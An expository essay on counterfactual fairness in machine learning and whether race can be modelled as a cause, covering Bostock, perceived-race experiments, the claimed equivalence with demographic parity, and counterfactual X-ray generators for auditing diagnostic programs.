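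*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court split over what to hold fixed when imagining an employee with a different sex. An employer had fired a gay man. The majority held his attraction to men fixed and compared him with a woman who was attracted to men. She would have kept her job, so the majority concluded that the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenters held his being gay fixed and compared him with a woman who was attracted to women, who would also have lost her job.

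Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, formally defines counterfactual fairness relative to a particular person's causal model, so two people with different models can disagree about whether the same criterion has been met. Similarly, the choice of graph determined whether race affected the COMPAS score.

### What the replies give up

Many researchers avoid the objection by changing how someone perceives a person's race. They define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the predominant view in causal inference. In a well-known experiment that Mossé and colleagues cite, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names.

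This reply leaves out any effects of race on the person before the encounter, and it makes the result depend on when the encounter begins. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case, decided in 2015, in which the US government accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latinos. A government expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops and estimated the effect of being Latino on what happened next. The judge objected that the analysis left out facts such as how drivers behaved towards the police. But if officers perceive a driver's ethnicity when they make the stop, their perception may already have affected that behaviour or how they recorded it, so holding the behaviour fixed could hide discrimination.

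Perceived race may be no easier to isolate. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people have no agreed perception of race. Mossé and colleagues add that an applicant's name can change how a reader interprets their university, home town and work experience.

The path-specific methods of Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) keep race in the causal graph and remove only the effects along paths that the analyst considers unfair. In the school example, an analyst who considers the path through schooling unfair would correct for the 7.5 points. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) grants that this approach seems able, in theory, to take account of how racial institutions shape people's lives. But it still starts by switching race from Black to white at the top of a diagram. If schooling is part of race, there is no path between the two to judge. Fawkes and colleagues add that both methods implicitly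 rely on ignorability, which selection bias can rule out.

A more modest reply is that developers use the causal model to state which influences they judge to be unfair. Silva writes that value judgements are part of the input to machine learning, and that counterfactual effects specify what to remove from a prediction and how. Loftus and colleagues argue that analysts who adjust for something like department choice often rely on causal beliefs anyway, so it is better to state them openly. Someone who gives this reply can no longer claim that the calculation discovers discrimination. A program that passes conforms to its developers' judgement, which others may reject.

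Silva also rejects the argument that race cannot be a cause because it has many parts and no single intervention controls them all. Kohler-Hausmann takes a less sweeping position, accepting that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they do this by persuading people who already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not by isolating race. On both accounts, a fairness test depends on a moral judgement about what should be equal.

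Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the counterfactual and the constructivist theory. They treat race as a summary of lower-level facts, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so "red" and "crimson" belong in separate models at different levels of detail. Likewise, changing someone's race means changing some of the facts that make it up, such as appearance, ancestry, name or schooling.

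The summary works well if every way of making the change has about the same effect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé changes the race it suggests, and so does changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, but the two changes may affect an employer differently. The program in the school example ignores names and deducts 10 points for a poorly funded school, so the effect of race on its scores could be anything from 0 to 10 points, depending on how much weight the analyst gives to changing the name and to changing the school. With this approach, we can't expect a single answer, but whether it is useful to treat race as a cause becomes largely an empirical question.

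### Is it just demographic parity?

Even if the counterfactuals make sense, they may not be worth the trouble. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the criterion is basically equivalent to giving every group the same distribution of predictions, which requires no causal model. They offer two theorems:

- Every counterfactually fair predictor has demographic parity.
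- A trivial modification can make any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

The first theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the sensitive attribute. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a then gives

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a′)

The first equality is counterfactual fairness. The second holds because the noise has the same distribution in both groups. Kusner and colleagues had described their criterion as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity, and Silva accepts this direction for the basic version of the criterion with independent noise.

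*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of Berkeley without confounding. In that model, unequal admission rates show that the process was not counterfactually fair, even though the gap disappears within departments. The implication fails if the noise is correlated with the attribute, as in the arrest records that selection had distorted. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness also allow unequal rates, for instance if the analyst accepts department choice as a fair reason for them.

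Silva objects mainly to the second theorem. Its proof takes the output of a predictor with demographic parity and calls it the person's noise, u. The modified predictor returns u, which doesn't change when the group changes, so the prediction stays the same. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that this works only because they can choose the causal model. If the model is already specified, demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

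In the coin example, calling the decision itself u would turn model 2 into model 1, replacing an unfair process with a fair one that generates the same data. Silva objects that calling a number "noise" does not make it a cause of anything.

Silva's own counterexample uses test scores that follow a bell curve in each group, with no confounding. A program rates each applicant by the distance from the average of their own group, in standard deviations:

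Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the applicant's group. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so the program has demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. Take an applicant one standard deviation above their group's average, whose rating is therefore 1:

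| ρ | Average rating in the other group | Standard deviation of that rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

Setting ρ to 1 means assuming that people keep their rank, as does using the equation X = U + 2A. If that equation is correct and U is independent of the group, any linear score with demographic parity is also counterfactually fair. Silva accepts such special cases but points out that they depend on the causal assumption.

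Rosenblatt and Witter also report an experiment on law-school and other data in which two simple methods for demographic parity beat three counterfactual ones in fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that one of the three merely left out race and sex, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace. In any case, real records cannot settle the dispute, because ρ cannot be determined from them. The simple methods are still attractive because they keep people in the same order within each group, and a developer can adopt this as a rule without claiming to know what anyone would have been like with a different race or sex.

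*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still accepts the claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that suggests the two differ. A university could admit equal shares of women and men but choose only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. This would satisfy demographic parity, whereas counterfactual fairness would correct for the barriers each applicant faced, if the assumed causal graph is right.

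### "The same patient" of another race

Suppose a Black patient's X-ray shows a large pleural effusion, diagnosed late because she had no regular doctor. One generator edits the X-ray by changing only the features a neural network uses to recognise race. Another uses a causal graph in which race affects access to care, so it also makes the effusion smaller. Each developer could describe the resulting image as showing the same patient if she were white.

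A constructivist would reject both descriptions. The first image shows her scan with different racial markers, and the second adds one estimated consequence of a different social position. Markers of sex are easier to name, since an X-ray shows bodily features such as breast tissue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish such features from sex as a social status, and their objection is about the status.

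The first image can still show whether a diagnostic program reacts to the markers, if the generator does not change the signs of disease. This is the perceived-race experiment with a program in place of the employer, except that doctors cannot fully check by eye what the generator changed.

Few real patients may have scans like the edited one. Mossé and colleagues raise this problem for résumés, and answer that an unusual comparison can still matter if there is a good moral argument for treating the two people alike. The argument is strong here, because two patients with the same effusion should get the same diagnosis, however rare their other features are.

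The auditor should also compare the scans patient by patient, because the original and edited scans can show equal rates of disease even when some patients' results change from healthy to diseased and others change the other way. But the pairing of edited scans with patients depends on the generator, and another generator could fit the same data with different pairs. An audit report should therefore state which features the generator changed and which it held fixed, instead of calling the edited scan the same patient of another race.
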